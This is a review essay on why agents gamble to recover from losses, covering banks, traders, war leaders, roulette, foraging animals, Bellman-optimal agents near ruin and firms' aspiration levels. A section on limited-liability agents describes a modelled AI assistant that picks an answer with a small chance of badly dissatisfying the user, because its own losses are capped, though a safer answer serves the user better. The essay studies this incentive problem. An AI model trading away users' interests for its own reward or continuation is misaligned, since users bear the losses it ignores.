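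The 2020 version of their study covers about 16,000 banks from 1985 to 1994 and 8,000 from 2005 to 2014. They counted a bank as distressed in a given quarter if it was in the bottom tenth for the period on both its capital ratio (owners' equity as a share of assets) and its Z-score. The Z-score adds the capital ratio to the average return on assets and divides the sum by the volatility of that return, so a low score means that a run of bad results could soon use up the bank's capital. About 3% to 4% of the observations met both conditions. Only about 2% of all banks failed within three years, but distressed banks were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to do so than others.

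Outside the crisis years, distressed banks raised their capital ratios by about 0.80 percentage points over the following year, relative to other banks. This is a large change, since their average ratio was 4.3% in the first period and 5.7% in the second. They were also losing about 7% of their equity each quarter, so without action the ratio would normally have fallen. In the first period, distressed banks cut loans by about 9% and dividends by about a quarter, again relative to other banks. They also raised new capital, mostly from parent companies, and paid slightly lower interest on deposits. During the financial crisis, the rise in the capital ratio was only about 0.3 points for distressed banks that received no government capital.

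Most observable measures of risk also improved. The average Z-score more than doubled in the first period, earnings became less volatile, and banks reduced their loans to their own executives. Some of the improvement in Z-scores might have happened anyway, because the study selected banks when their scores were unusually bad. That selection explains the smaller dividends, fewer loans and new capital less convincingly. If limited liability had dominated these decisions, the owners should have done the opposite.

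The results could still mislead if the banks that gambled had failed within the year, leaving only the cautious ones to measure. Ben-David and colleagues therefore looked at changes over a single quarter, when fewer banks would have dropped out, and found improvements at a similar pace. They also found that banks that later failed had, on average, cut their assets, liabilities and staff. These banks' capital ratios still fell sharply, because they made large losses and most did not raise new capital. However, in the first period, banks that later failed had paid higher interest on deposits than other distressed banks, which fits the gambling story.

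Averages can hide a minority of banks that gamble. Ben-David and his co-authors think it likely that some distressed banks do take more risk, and note that limited liability may have made the others less cautious than they would have been without it. Banks could also have taken risks that none of the measures picked up. Earlier studies also disagree. The paper cites Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen, who found that banks tended to hold riskier assets after their share prices had slumped. It also cites Bidder and colleagues, who found that banks hit by losses on oil loans in 2014 reduced their borrowing.

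The banks may have behaved differently from the thrifts because they were not as far behind. Regulators let many thrifts operate for years after they became insolvent, while the typical distressed commercial bank still had capital equal to 4% to 6% of its assets, at least on paper. In the earlier example, owners with more than 5 at stake refused the gamble. The study therefore provides good evidence about weak banks, but much less about banks whose owners have nothing left to lose.

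Supervisors may also leave banks little time to reach that point. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, find that most bank failures result from a supervisor's decision to close the bank. During the financial crisis, stricter supervisors made troubled banks recognize more of their losses and closed them sooner. In the few years after a 1991 law required regulators to intervene early in weak banks, distressed banks rebuilt their capital over 50% faster than before, but this difference had disappeared by the second period. The law's restrictions do not fully explain the caution, because Ben-David and his co-authors' main results held when they left out the banks subject to those restrictions.

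Longer records show that banks tend to grow quickly well before they fail. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses accounts from about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, again leaving out thrifts. More than 5,000 of these banks failed. Their assets grew by 34% after inflation between ten and three years before failure, then shrank over the last two years. Bad loans piled up mainly in the last five years, which means that much of the growth came before the banks were clearly in trouble. One explanation Correia and colleagues suggest is that bankers were too optimistic about how many borrowers would repay. Lending too much in good times and retreating after losses is a different pattern from gambling for resurrection.

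A shrinking bank can still gamble with its remaining assets, so a fall in total assets alone does not rule out gambling. In the data since 1959, insured deposits flowed into failing banks in the five years before they failed. Insured depositors evidently did little to restrain these banks, which would have made gambling easier for any owner who wanted to gamble.

### Traders who hide their losses

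An individual employee can gamble to recover losses even when a bank's owners and managers might not. *Prospect Theory predictions in the field* (Abdel-khalik, 2014) collected 60 cases of extreme risk-taking under weak accounting controls, which together cost more than $140 billion. The people responsible were all young men, and almost all of them had doubled down after losing. Abdel-khalik considers this behaviour consistent with prospect theory, but the traders also had strong practical reasons to keep going.

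Nick Leeson's losses at Barings, a London merchant bank, show how hard these motives are to separate. Leeson traded futures in Singapore and also ran the office that settled his trades, so he could hide losses in error account 88888. He said he first used it to conceal a colleague's mistake of about £20,000. By the end of 1994, the hidden losses exceeded £200 million. He had also sold options that would earn money if the Japanese stock market stayed calm but lose heavily if it moved sharply, a form of rare-catastrophe gamble. After the Kobe earthquake in January 1995, he bought heavily into futures that would profit only if the market rose. It kept falling, and Barings collapsed in February with losses of more than £800 million.

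Prospect theory can explain why someone in Leeson's position would refuse to accept the first loss, because a hidden loss on an open position is still a paper loss. Once he has hidden it, the fear of discovery is enough to keep him betting. If he closes his position and confesses, he will probably lose his job and may go to prison. A bet with a 48% chance of recovering the money gives him the same chance of escaping, and losing the bet may not make his punishment much worse. The fear of discovery does not explain why he hid the first loss, particularly if it was small enough to admit safely.

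Bonuses alone reward a trader for taking risks even when he is level, and encourage him to aim beyond zero when he is behind. Suppose he receives 10% of any annual profit and pays nothing towards a loss. When he is level, an even bet to win or lose $1 million earns him an average of $50,000 but earns his employer nothing, even before the bonus is paid. If he is already $1 million down, the same bet cannot earn him a bonus, because winning only brings him back to zero. He must bet enough to have a chance of ending the year with a profit. If he can hide his losses and report only his gains, he can collect a bonus without making any profit.

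Abdel-khalik's cases cannot show which of these motives matters most. They also cannot show how common loss chasing is, because people learn about rogue traders mainly when they fail. If 1,000 traders each lose $1 million and follow the earlier plan of doubling up to seven times, about 990 recover, and nobody may ever hear of them. The other ten lose $128 million each and become scandals. Traders who accept a $1 million loss never appear on a list of scandals, however many there are, so almost every trader on the list will have doubled down even if hardly any traders do. Abdel-khalik acknowledges that the cases are not systematic enough for standard statistical methods. Complete trading records, such as the brokerage data that Heimer and colleagues used, are better evidence of how often people extend their losses.

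### Leaders who lose office if they lose the war

A political leader who loses a war may also lose his position, his freedom or his life. In Downs and Rocke's 1994 model, the leader knows more than the citizens about how a conflict is likely to turn out. He may also be more adventurous than they are, but they cannot observe this directly. If citizens remove leaders who do badly, they discourage reckless wars, but they also give a losing leader a reason to fight on in the hope of a late victory.

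The citizens in this model would have less of a problem if they knew as much as the leader. Goemans and Fey show that leaders can have a reason to gamble even when everyone knows the odds. In their model, the leader stays in office if at least half of a group of supporters back him, and each supporter is more likely to back him if the war goes well. The supporters would be better off if they could commit to keeping a leader who makes peace on poor terms, but he cannot trust such a promise because they will have no reason to keep him once the war is over.

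For example, suppose there are 200 supporters, and each backs the leader with a probability equal to the share of the disputed territory that the country wins. If the leader settles for 40% of the territory, his chance of staying in office is less than 1%. If he instead takes a gamble with equal chances of winning 30% or 50%, his chance of staying in office rises to about 26%, although the country's average share is the same. A leader who settles for 60% is almost certain to stay in office. A gamble with equal chances of winning 50% or 70% would cut his chance to about 76%, so he prefers to settle.

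The leader who expects 40% can improve his chances of staying in office further by risking total defeat. If he takes a gamble with a two-thirds chance of winning 60% and a one-third chance of winning nothing, the country still ends up with 40% on average, but he stays in office about two-thirds of the time. He loses office after any poor result, so total defeat is little worse for him than a smaller loss. In the model, a losing leader's best gamble can likewise be one that ends in either total defeat or an outcome good enough to keep him in power. Goemans and Fey admit that real leaders can't design their gambles so precisely.

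The enemy can sometimes prevent such a gamble by offering better terms. In the model, it does so if its own leader's survival depends more on the outcome than the losing leader's does. Otherwise it prefers to let him gamble.

Goemans and Fey apply this argument to Germany's decision in January 1917 to let submarines attack merchant ships without restriction. By then, German leaders expected to lose a long war. Many of them were unwilling to reward the working class with political reform, so they feared that a peace without large gains would bring down the monarchy. British leaders were more willing to extend the vote, so they depended less on the terms of peace. Britain knew that Germany might resort to unrestricted submarine warfare, but still demanded terms that German leaders were bound to reject.

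According to the records, German leaders understood the danger. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had called the plan an all-or-nothing gamble, and Field Marshal Hindenburg expected it to bring the United States into the war. When the chancellor asked what would happen if the submarines failed, the naval command asked what he expected to happen without them. The United States entered the war that April.

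This evidence explains why the leaders wanted to gamble, but it is less clear that the gamble was bad for Germany on average. The navy predicted it could force Britain to negotiate before American troops arrived. Goemans and Fey argue that the campaign made both victory and total defeat more likely without improving the expected result, but this is hard to establish for a decision made only once. They chose the case because it fitted their theory and had major consequences, and they accept that testing the theory would require many more wars.

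### Leaders who are responsible for the war

In *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, Prorok (2013) ran a broader test with data she collected on 479 government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars fought between 1980 and 2010. She classed a leader as culpable if he was in charge when the war began or had close political ties to the leader who was. She expected culpable leaders to be punished more harshly if they did badly, because their supporters and enemies would hold them responsible. A new leader without such ties could blame his predecessor and make peace more safely.

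Wars were less likely to end while culpable leaders were in power, and these leaders were less likely to make concessions. Their wars were also more likely to end in either major victory or total defeat. This wider spread of outcomes suggests that culpable leaders were taking larger risks, whereas stubbornness alone could explain the longer wars. Prorok judged success by each side's original aims, so a rebel group that sought independence and gained only autonomy had won a partial victory. She also found that culpable leaders were more likely than others to be punished after doing badly, which supports the proposed motive. In *Led Astray*, Prorok (2018) argues that the danger of punishment is particularly serious for rebels and for government leaders at high risk.

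These comparisons cannot fully separate the effects of responsibility for a war from those of a leader's character. People who start wars may be more committed to their aims or more willing to take risks, whatever punishment they expect. A government or rebel group may also replace its leader because it has already decided to make peace. Prorok tried to account for this by matching similar cases and examining when new leaders came to power, but no statistical adjustment can capture everything that leads a group to change its leader.

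The same behaviour can also be read through prospect theory. The political scientists Rose McDermott and Jack Levy have used it to explain why leaders who believe they are losing may accept risks they would normally avoid. McDermott applies it to President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, which he ordered after months of unsuccessful diplomacy. Levy has also stressed that a leader's reference point is hard to establish.

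Whether Germany was ahead or behind at the end of 1916 depends on the reference point. Its armies held most of Belgium, part of northern France and Russian Poland, so it had gained territory compared with its 1914 borders. It was behind compared with its war aims, but still ahead compared with the defeat its leaders expected. A researcher who uses the war aims as the reference point can explain the submarine campaign, but needs evidence from before the decision that German leaders judged their position that way. Their repeated demands for an acceptable peace are some evidence of this. The same demands also support Goemans and Fey, who take an acceptable peace to be one that would keep the leaders in power.

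Prorok's comparison is similarly ambiguous. A leader who takes over in the middle of a losing war inherits his predecessor's front line but is less likely to be punished for making peace, which would lead him to settle sooner. He may also measure gains and losses from the day he took office, so that his predecessor's defeats do not feel like losses to him, and this would have the same effect.

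## Ruin and targets: how risk-neutral agents come to gamble

In Goemans and Fey's model, a losing leader gambles because only a good enough result will keep him in office. A roulette player who needs a fixed sum of money is in a similar position, and her case is simple enough to calculate exactly.

### Bold play

Suppose the player has 100 and needs 200 by tonight, and any smaller sum is useless to her. On an American wheel, a bet on red wins with a probability of 18/38. If she stakes everything on one spin, she gets her 200 about 47% of the time. If she bets 1 at a time until she has either 200 or nothing, her chance of success is

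1 / (1 + (20/18)^100)

or about 1 in 37,650. Each bet costs her a nineteenth of her stake on average. She makes about 1,900 bets of 1, which is enough for the casino's advantage to consume almost all her money. The single spin costs her only 5.26 on average. Bets of 10 fall in between, with a 26% chance of success.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved the general result in their book *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). Schweinsberg explains in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (2018) that a gambler facing unfavourable odds should always stake everything she has, or just enough to reach her target if that is less. Dubins and Savage called this bold play. A player with 50 who needs 200 stakes all 50 and, if she wins, all 100, so she succeeds about 22% of the time. A player with 150 stakes only the 50 she needs, which leaves her 100 for another try if she loses, so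 she succeeds about 72% of the time.

The result depends on the odds being unfavourable. With fair odds, the player with 100 would have a 50% chance however she bet. If red won 20 times in 38, she would almost certainly succeed with bets of 1, but would have only a 53% chance with a single bet. A table limit can also change the best stake. Schweinsberg shows that when the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, the gambler can sometimes do better by staking slightly less than bold play requires, so that a loss leaves her with a more useful sum.

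The roulette player may be risk neutral and still gamble because, like the trader whose reward depended only on ending the day at zero or better, she is rewarded only for reaching her target. She would take a 1% chance if she had no better option, whereas the prospect-theory agent needed a 45.7% chance of recovery to risk doubling its loss.

But a target makes an agent gamble only if the agent can't reach it safely. The player gambles because no safe course would get her to the target. If she could earn 1 a day and had no deadline, she would wait 100 days instead.

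### Animals that must survive the night

A small bird in winter faces a similar problem, because it cannot feed at night and will starve before morning unless it has stored enough energy by dusk. In 1980, Caraco, Martindale and Whittam offered yellow-eyed juncos a choice between a feeder that always gave the same number of seeds and one that gave a varying number with the same average. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, the birds preferred the constant feeder when they were getting plenty of energy and the variable one when they were getting too little.

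Stephens turned this into the energy-budget rule in 1981. An animal should avoid risk if it can expect to have enough energy to survive the night, and take risks if it cannot. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation. Suppose the bird needs reserves of R, and its reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Its chance of surviving is

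1 − Φ((R − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If m is below R, a larger s puts more of the distribution above the line. If m is above R, a larger s puts more of it below. The table shows the results for a bird that needs 100.

| Average reserves at dusk | Survival with little variation (s = 5) | Survival with much variation (s = 20) |
|---|---|---|
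| 160 | almost 100% | 99.9% |
| 105 | 84% | 60% |
| 95 | 16% | 40% |
| 40 | almost 0% | 0.1% |

The choice of feeder matters a lot at 95 or 105 but hardly at all at 40 or 160. Lim and colleagues therefore propose a gradual version of the rule, in which natural selection strongly favours the predicted choice only near the threshold, because an animal far above or below it loses almost nothing by choosing differently.

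At dusk, the value of energy jumps from nothing to its full amount at the threshold. Earlier in the day, a bird that is slightly short can still catch up. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) shows that this chance to catch up smooths the jump into an S-shaped curve. The curve looks like prospect theory's value function, and McDermott and colleagues have argued that the energy-budget rule gives prospect theory an evolutionary justification. Houston and Rosenström reject the argument because prospect theory, unlike the rule, does not describe rational behaviour.

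An animal may also have more than one threshold. In an example from Houston and Rosenström, surviving the night is worth 5, and surviving with enough energy to reproduce is worth 7. Suppose an animal can expect to end the day between the two thresholds. A constant food source gives it 5. A moderately variable source gives it an even chance of 5 or 7, for an average of 6. A highly variable source gives it an even chance of 0 or 7, for an average of 3.5. The animal should therefore take some risk, but not the largest available. In one experiment, rufous hummingbirds preferred an intermediate level of variation.

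The evidence for the energy-budget rule is weak overall. Houston and Rosenström cite a review by Kacelnik and El Mouden in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch between avoiding and seeking risk. Some results contradict the rule. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice deprived of food or water avoided risk when the reward was sucrose, while mice that were not deprived were indifferent to risk. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* found that rats avoided risky food patches when they could travel quickly between patches, but neither avoided nor sought them when longer travel made food harder to get.

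Some of these experiments may not have tested the rule fairly. A hungry animal should gamble only if the safe option would leave it below the survival threshold, and a hungry mouse in a laboratory may expect to get enough food. Lim and colleagues add that negative results tend to come from larger species, for which one bad day is rarely fatal. But these explanations are convincing only if researchers can establish the animal's threshold beforehand.

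The rule also has trouble with sequences of choices. A bird that gambles and loses is even further below the threshold, so it should gamble again. According to Houston and Rosenström, the rule never predicts that an animal will abandon the variable option after a loss. Yet monkeys and people often repeat a choice that was just rewarded and switch after one that was not. The rule shows when gambling would help an animal survive, but it does not reliably predict what animals do.

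### An agent that cannot return from ruin

The bird has to meet one deadline at dusk, but the agent in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, a preprint by Chen (2026), could be ruined at any step. The agent has S units of some resource. If S falls to zero or below, it enters ruin, an absorbing state, which it can never leave. At each step it chooses between a safe action, which changes S by a fixed amount s, and a risky action, which adds w with probability p and otherwise changes S by l, a negative number. Its reward is the change in S.

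The agent chooses the action that gives the higher total of immediate reward and discounted future value. The Bellman equation expresses this as

V(S) = max{ s + βV(S + s), p[w + βV(S + w)] + (1 − p)[l + βV(S + l)] }

Here V(S) is the value of having S units, and β is the discount factor, so anything one step later counts β times as much. The first expression is the value of playing safe and the second is the value of gambling. If S is zero or below, V(S) is a fixed penalty. The equation does not include a taste for risk or a reference point.

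When conditions are improving, the agent is cautious near ruin. In one of Chen's examples, the safe action adds 1 unit, while the risky action adds 24 with a 65% chance and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a penalty of 100 for ruin, the agent plays safe whenever it has 30 units or fewer, because a single loss would then ruin it. Far from ruin, gambling at every step is worth 5.1/0.05, or 102. An agent that gambled near ruin would risk losing that future value as well as incurring the penalty, so it accepts smaller gains until it can survive a loss.

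When conditions are declining, the safe action no longer protects the agent. In Chen's example, that action loses 16 at every step. The risky action has a 40% chance of gaining 30 and a 60% chance of losing 50, for an average loss of 18. The discount factor is again 0.95, but the penalty for ruin is now 100,000.

Suppose the agent has 10 units left. Playing safe ruins it immediately and is worth −16 − 95,000, or −95,016. Gambling ruins it with a 60% chance but otherwise brings it to 40 units. From there it can take two safe steps, to 24 and then 8, before it has to gamble again. Solving the Bellman equation gives having 40 units a value of about −78,400, so gambling is worth

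−18 + 0.95 × (0.4 × −78,400 + 0.6 × −100,000) ≈ −86,800

The agent therefore gambles, although the risky action loses 2 more on average than the safe one. Gambling lets it survive for about three steps on average instead of one. Chen finds that it gambles only in the 16 states nearest to ruin. With 17 units or more, it takes the safe action because it can do so without being ruined.

Both actions lose on average, so ruin is eventually certain, and winning the gamble only postpones it. The agent values the delay because it discounts the future. Without discounting, the penalty for ruin would count the same whenever it came, and the agent would take the safe step because it loses less. The penalty also has to be large. With 10 units left and a discount factor of 0.95, the agent gambles only if the penalty exceeds about 360. In all 69 versions of the declining environment that Chen tested, the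 agent gambled in the states closest to ruin.

The agent's choices resemble those described by prospect theory, in which people are cautious over gains and seek risk over losses. Prospect theory explains the risk seeking with a convex value curve. In decline, however, the agent's V(S) is a staircase that flattens as the agent gets further from ruin, so it lacks that convexity.

Chen also compares the value the agent would lose after a bad gamble with the value it would gain after a good one. In the growth example, the ratio of loss to gain settles at about 2.23 far from ruin, almost the same as the 1992 estimate of loss aversion. This match means little because the ratio depends on the odds. Even when wins and losses are the same size, it ranges from 1.55 to 4.34 as the chance of winning rises from 55% to 80%. Far from ruin, both changes in value also become tiny, and the agent always chooses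 the risky action, whereas a loss-averse person often turns down favourable bets.

An agent can learn this behaviour without knowing the odds. Chen trained one with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. After 500,000 episodes, it had learned to be cautious near ruin in growth but to gamble there in decline. The model is very simple, with one resource, two actions and a single point of ruin. It leaves out probability weighting, framing and reference points, and Chen does not claim that it explains human behaviour.

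### Agents with a limited budget

Chen's agent counts every loss in full and pays a penalty for ruin. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent that can lose no more than it has. It starts with a budget, adds each reward to it, and has to stop when the budget reaches zero. If its budget is b and an action would bring a reward of R, it receives the clipped reward

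max(−b, R)

For example, an agent with a budget of 10 counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10. The value of having b at time t is then

v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) v_{t+1}(b′)

where E means the average and the sum covers every positive budget b′ that the agent might have next. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the first term limited liability. It rewards risk because someone else bears any loss beyond the budget, as creditors do when an insolvent bank gambles. They call the second term survival. It encourages caution because an agent with no budget earns no further rewards.

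In the main example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If this runs out, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. The reward is 10 for a satisfied user, 1 for a neutral one, −20 for a dissatisfied one and −100 for a very dissatisfied one. The table shows the average reward from each action when the assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left.

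| Action | Possible rewards | True average | Clipped average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant gives the very detailed one because it counts both −20 and −100 as −10. It would make the same choice if the worst outcome were −1,000. The very detailed answer succeeds 95% of the time, which makes it close to a gamble with a small chance of catastrophe. In the last round, the assistant prefers it whenever its budget is below 50.

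With more rounds to come, the assistant has more to lose if the conversation ends. But it takes ten requests for more detail to add as much to the budget as one successful answer, so the assistant will accept a 5% risk of ending the conversation unless a great deal of future reward is at stake. Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculate that it stops choosing the risky answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

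They prove more generally how the budget and the time left affect the agent's choice:

- With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest true average reward. The budget it needs for this falls as the end approaches. In the assistant's case, 500 is enough with five rounds left, because even five losses of 100 cannot end the conversation early.
- With a small budget and a long future, the agent chooses the action most likely to keep it going. A slight improvement in its chance of surviving the next step can outweigh a larger immediate reward if the future is worth much more than that reward and does not depend too heavily on its next budget. A related theorem covers the chance of surviving until the end.
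- With a small budget near the end, the agent considers only how much it could gain and how likely that is. The size of the possible loss no longer affects its choice.

The last theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the agent may also take such risks when the condition does not hold. In the assistant's last round, the theorem guarantees that it chooses the very detailed answer only for budgets up to 0.5, but direct calculation shows that it does so for every budget below 50. Using the theorem as a safety limit would therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

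A coin game shows the effect of time more simply. An agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1, while the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the agent runs out of money, and the agent doesn't owe any remaining loss. With three rounds to play, the agent ends with about $6.88 on average if it starts with the golden coin and $6.50 if it starts with the silver one. With ten rounds, those averages are $10 and $11, so the agent no longer gambles at the start.

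Jarne Ornia and colleagues described this game to five language models. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In the three-round game, all three chose gold when told to take as much time as they needed and silver when told to answer quickly. In the ten-round game, they chose silver. The other two models always chose silver. The test was informal, and the researchers do not present it as statistical evidence. The instructions did not say whether a player who lost $10 would still owe the $9 she did not have. GPT-4o counted the debt and chose silver, while o3 assumed that the loss stopped at zero and chose gold. So the models may have differed in how they understood the rules as well as in how well they reasoned.

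### Distance from a threshold and distance from a reference point

Suppose two agents in Chen's declining environment each have 10 units. One has fallen from 1,000 and the other has climbed from 5. They make the same choice, because the Bellman equation depends only on what they have now. Under prospect theory, the first agent may still measure its losses from 1,000 and the second its gains from 5, so they may choose differently. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model, the agent's choice depends on its budget and the number of rounds left, and earlier gains and losses matter only through their effect on the budget.

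Such an agent can still respond to past results if it learns something about the odds from them. A trader who has lost five times may reasonably conclude that her strategy is bad. To separate this from the effect of a reference point, an experimenter has to keep the odds known and the present position fixed, and change only how the agent got there. Imas's experiment came close to this, since handing over the lost money changed neither the odds nor how much people would take home in the end. An agent that cared only about its distance from ruin would have bet the same whether or not it had handed over its losses, but people who had done so bet less.

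People sometimes behave as if a threshold matters. Lejarraga and Hertwig imagine someone who needs €10,000 for urgent medical treatment and can have either €2,000 for certain or a 10% chance of €10,000. They expect him to gamble, although the sure sum is twice the gamble's average payout. Prospect theory predicts that he will take the sure sum if he measures gains and losses from his present wealth. But if he measures them from the €10,000 he needs, the theory's 1992 estimates, with probability weighting, predict that he will narrowly prefer the gamble.

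Worse odds would distinguish between the two explanations. If the chance of getting €10,000 were only 5%, the prospect-theory agent would take the €2,000, even with €10,000 as its reference point. Someone who would die without treatment and could not raise the rest of the money any other way would still gamble.

The offer of a partial recovery would also help distinguish a reference point from a threshold. An agent that counts from a reference point is better off 20 behind than 100 behind, so it may accept a safe improvement that still leaves it short. The roulette player who needs 200 tonight gets nothing from ending with 180. If a manager's bonus depends on matching last year's profit, that profit is a threshold for her even if she has no feelings about falling behind it. Offering her a certain way to recover most of the shortfall would help show whether she also treats it as a reference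 point.

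## Firms between an aspiration and a survival point

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described how firms set their own targets. In their theory, managers compare the firm's results with an aspiration level, the performance they treat as the line between success and failure, rather than looking for the most profitable course of action. If results are above that level, they mostly carry on as before. If results fall short, they search for a solution, starting close to the problem and to what the firm already does. If that fails, they search more widely and may accept a risky project they would have rejected in a good year.

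### How firms set the aspiration level

Managers can compare results with the firm's own past or with the results of similar firms. For a historical aspiration level, researchers commonly use a weighted average:

A(t) = aA(t − 1) + (1 − a)P(t − 1)

Here A(t) is the aspiration level in year t, P(t − 1) is the previous year's performance, and a is a number between 0 and 1. This is the earlier rule for a person's moving reference point, with a equal to 1 − h. For a social aspiration level, researchers often use the average performance of other firms in the same year.

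Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, applied both methods to 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. They chose the values of a that best fitted the firms' investment decisions, which were 0.1 for return on equity and 0.3 for return on assets. With values this low, aspiration levels adjust quickly to recent results. Suppose a shipbuilder's return on equity falls from a long-standing 10% to 2% and stays there. With a = 0.1, the firm is 8 points below its aspiration level in the first bad year but only 0.8 points below in the second. It would stay far below that level only if its return kept falling. Falling below the aspiration level in this industry therefore means little more than doing worse than last year.

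Whether a firm is behind can depend on what it is compared with. A firm that earned 4% last year and 6% this year is ahead of its own past but behind rivals that earned 8%. Among the shipbuilders, falling below the level set by a firm's own past affected investment, while falling below the level set by its rivals had no clear effect. Greve had earlier found that the level set by rivals had strong effects among radio stations. Audia and Greve suggest that managers look to rivals when firms are alike and to their own history when they consider their firm unique. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results.

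### Attention to survival

Cyert and March's theory predicts that managers accept more risk when the firm falls below its aspiration level, and researchers usually read prospect theory the same way. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, found an exception when losses could be ruinous. They studied 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe, and 71% sought risk when returns were below target and no loss could be ruinous. This held for different amounts and for both personal and business decisions. When the researchers added the possibility of ruinous loss for 75 of the managers, 64% of them switched to avoiding risk.

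In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) concluded that managers give little attention to estimated probabilities and focus heavily on critical performance targets. In *Risk Taking*, Shapira later surveyed 700 managers and found that they think in scenarios and that the need to avoid particularly dangerous results strongly influences them.

March and Shapira turned these observations into a formal model in 1992. It adds a survival point, the level of resources below which an organization ceases to exist, and runs as follows:

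1. The firm begins a period with some stock of resources.
2. Its managers focus on either the aspiration level or the survival point.
3. If they focus on the aspiration level, they take more risk the further the firm is below it. If they focus on the survival point, they take less risk the closer the firm is to it.
4. Chance raises or lowers the firm's resources, and the possible changes are larger when managers take more risk. If resources fall to the survival point, the firm is finished.
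5. The aspiration level adjusts to the firm's experience, and the next period begins.

Suppose the survival point is 0, the aspiration level stays at 100, and managers always take an even bet for half the distance to the point they are focusing on.

| Resources | Bet if watching the aspiration level | Bet if watching the survival point | Bet if watching the nearer point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
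| 60 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 45 | 5 | 5 |

If managers watch whichever point is nearer, they take more risk as resources fall from 100 to 50, then less as ruin approaches. If they watch only the aspiration level, a firm with 40 falls to 10 if it loses its first bet and is ruined if it also loses the second, so it has a one-in-four chance of ruin within two bets. If they watch only the survival point, they never stake more than half of what the firm has, so no single bet can ruin it.

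March and Shapira allowed for several rules about when attention shifts. The nearest-point rule comes from Audia and Greve, who add that more resources lower a firm's survival point because the firm can endure more bad years. Managers of a large firm should therefore still focus on the aspiration level when performance is low enough to make managers of a small firm focus on survival.

This account conflicts with the calculations for risk-neutral agents near ruin, in which agents are cautious when caution can save them and gamble when it can't. Managers who focus on the survival point become cautious in both cases, even if caution only delays failure.

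### Threat rigidity

In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton also predicted caution under threat, but for a different reason. According to their threat-rigidity thesis, as Audia and Greve describe it, a threat causes stress and anxiety, which restrict how people process information and make their behaviour less flexible. Managers then fail to come up with risky alternatives, whereas in March and Shapira's model they may see such an alternative and reject it.

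The two explanations call for different remedies. An outside adviser with a detailed plan might help managers who cannot think of one, but managers who fear for the firm's survival would need more resources before they accepted it. A rigid firm can still fail. A shipyard that keeps building tankers after demand for them has collapsed may be heading for bankruptcy.

### Bowman's paradox

Edward Bowman reported in 1980 that, within most of the industries he studied, companies with higher average returns had less variable returns. This became known as Bowman's paradox because investors normally expect a higher average return in exchange for more risk. The pattern could arise because managers gamble when returns are low, which would give poor performers the most variable results.

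The same pattern can appear when every firm takes the same risk. Suppose each firm has a 90% chance of earning 10% in any year and a 10% chance of losing 40%. Over five years, about 59% of firms have no bad year, so they average 10% with no variation. About 33% have one bad year, which gives them an average return of zero and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The rare, large losses alone would make low returns go with high variability across these firms, even though no firm changed its behaviour after a loss.

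Measuring performance and risk-taking over the same years also makes it unclear which came first. Bad management could make returns both low and erratic even if managers had no desire to recover losses. Better tests measure performance first and risk-taking afterwards, preferably by examining particular decisions.

### Shipbuilders, start-ups and firms near bankruptcy

Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies in which performance below the aspiration level affected firms' risk-taking. Low performers took more risk in four of them and less in the other two. Miller and Bromiley (1990) and Wiseman and Bromiley (1996), who found less risk-taking, had predicted more, so wishful interpretation probably doesn't explain their results.

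Of the four, Miller and Chen's *Variable organizational risk preferences* (2004) most directly challenges the idea that managers become cautious near ruin. Miller and Chen tested March and Shapira's model with company data. Their weakest group was firms in the bottom tenth on Altman's bankruptcy score, which combines accounting ratios to predict failure. Declining performance increased risk-taking in this group, as it did among medium and strong performers, though the size of the effect differed between groups.

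Audia and Greve thought that analyzing large and small firms together might hide opposite responses. They examined investment by the 11 shipbuilders, which had between about 540 and 78,000 employees, over 178 firm-years. Expanding a shipyard is risky because demand for ships fluctuates and specialized machinery is hard to sell. Across all firms, a fall in return on equity below the historical aspiration level had no significant effect on growth in machinery. When they allowed the response to vary with firm size, they found that small firms invested less as performance worsened, while large firms invested more.

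Their coefficients imply that if return on equity falls a further 10 percentage points below aspiration, the smallest firm ends the year with about 7% less machinery than it would otherwise have had, and the largest with about 31% more. The effect switches from negative to positive at roughly 1,600 employees for machinery, but at roughly 6,600 for a broader measure that includes other assets and staff, so the data do not show a clear border between small and large firms. When performance is measured by return on assets, the largest firms show no significant response in overall expansion (p = 0.18), so the evidence for boldness in large firms is weaker than the evidence for caution in small ones.

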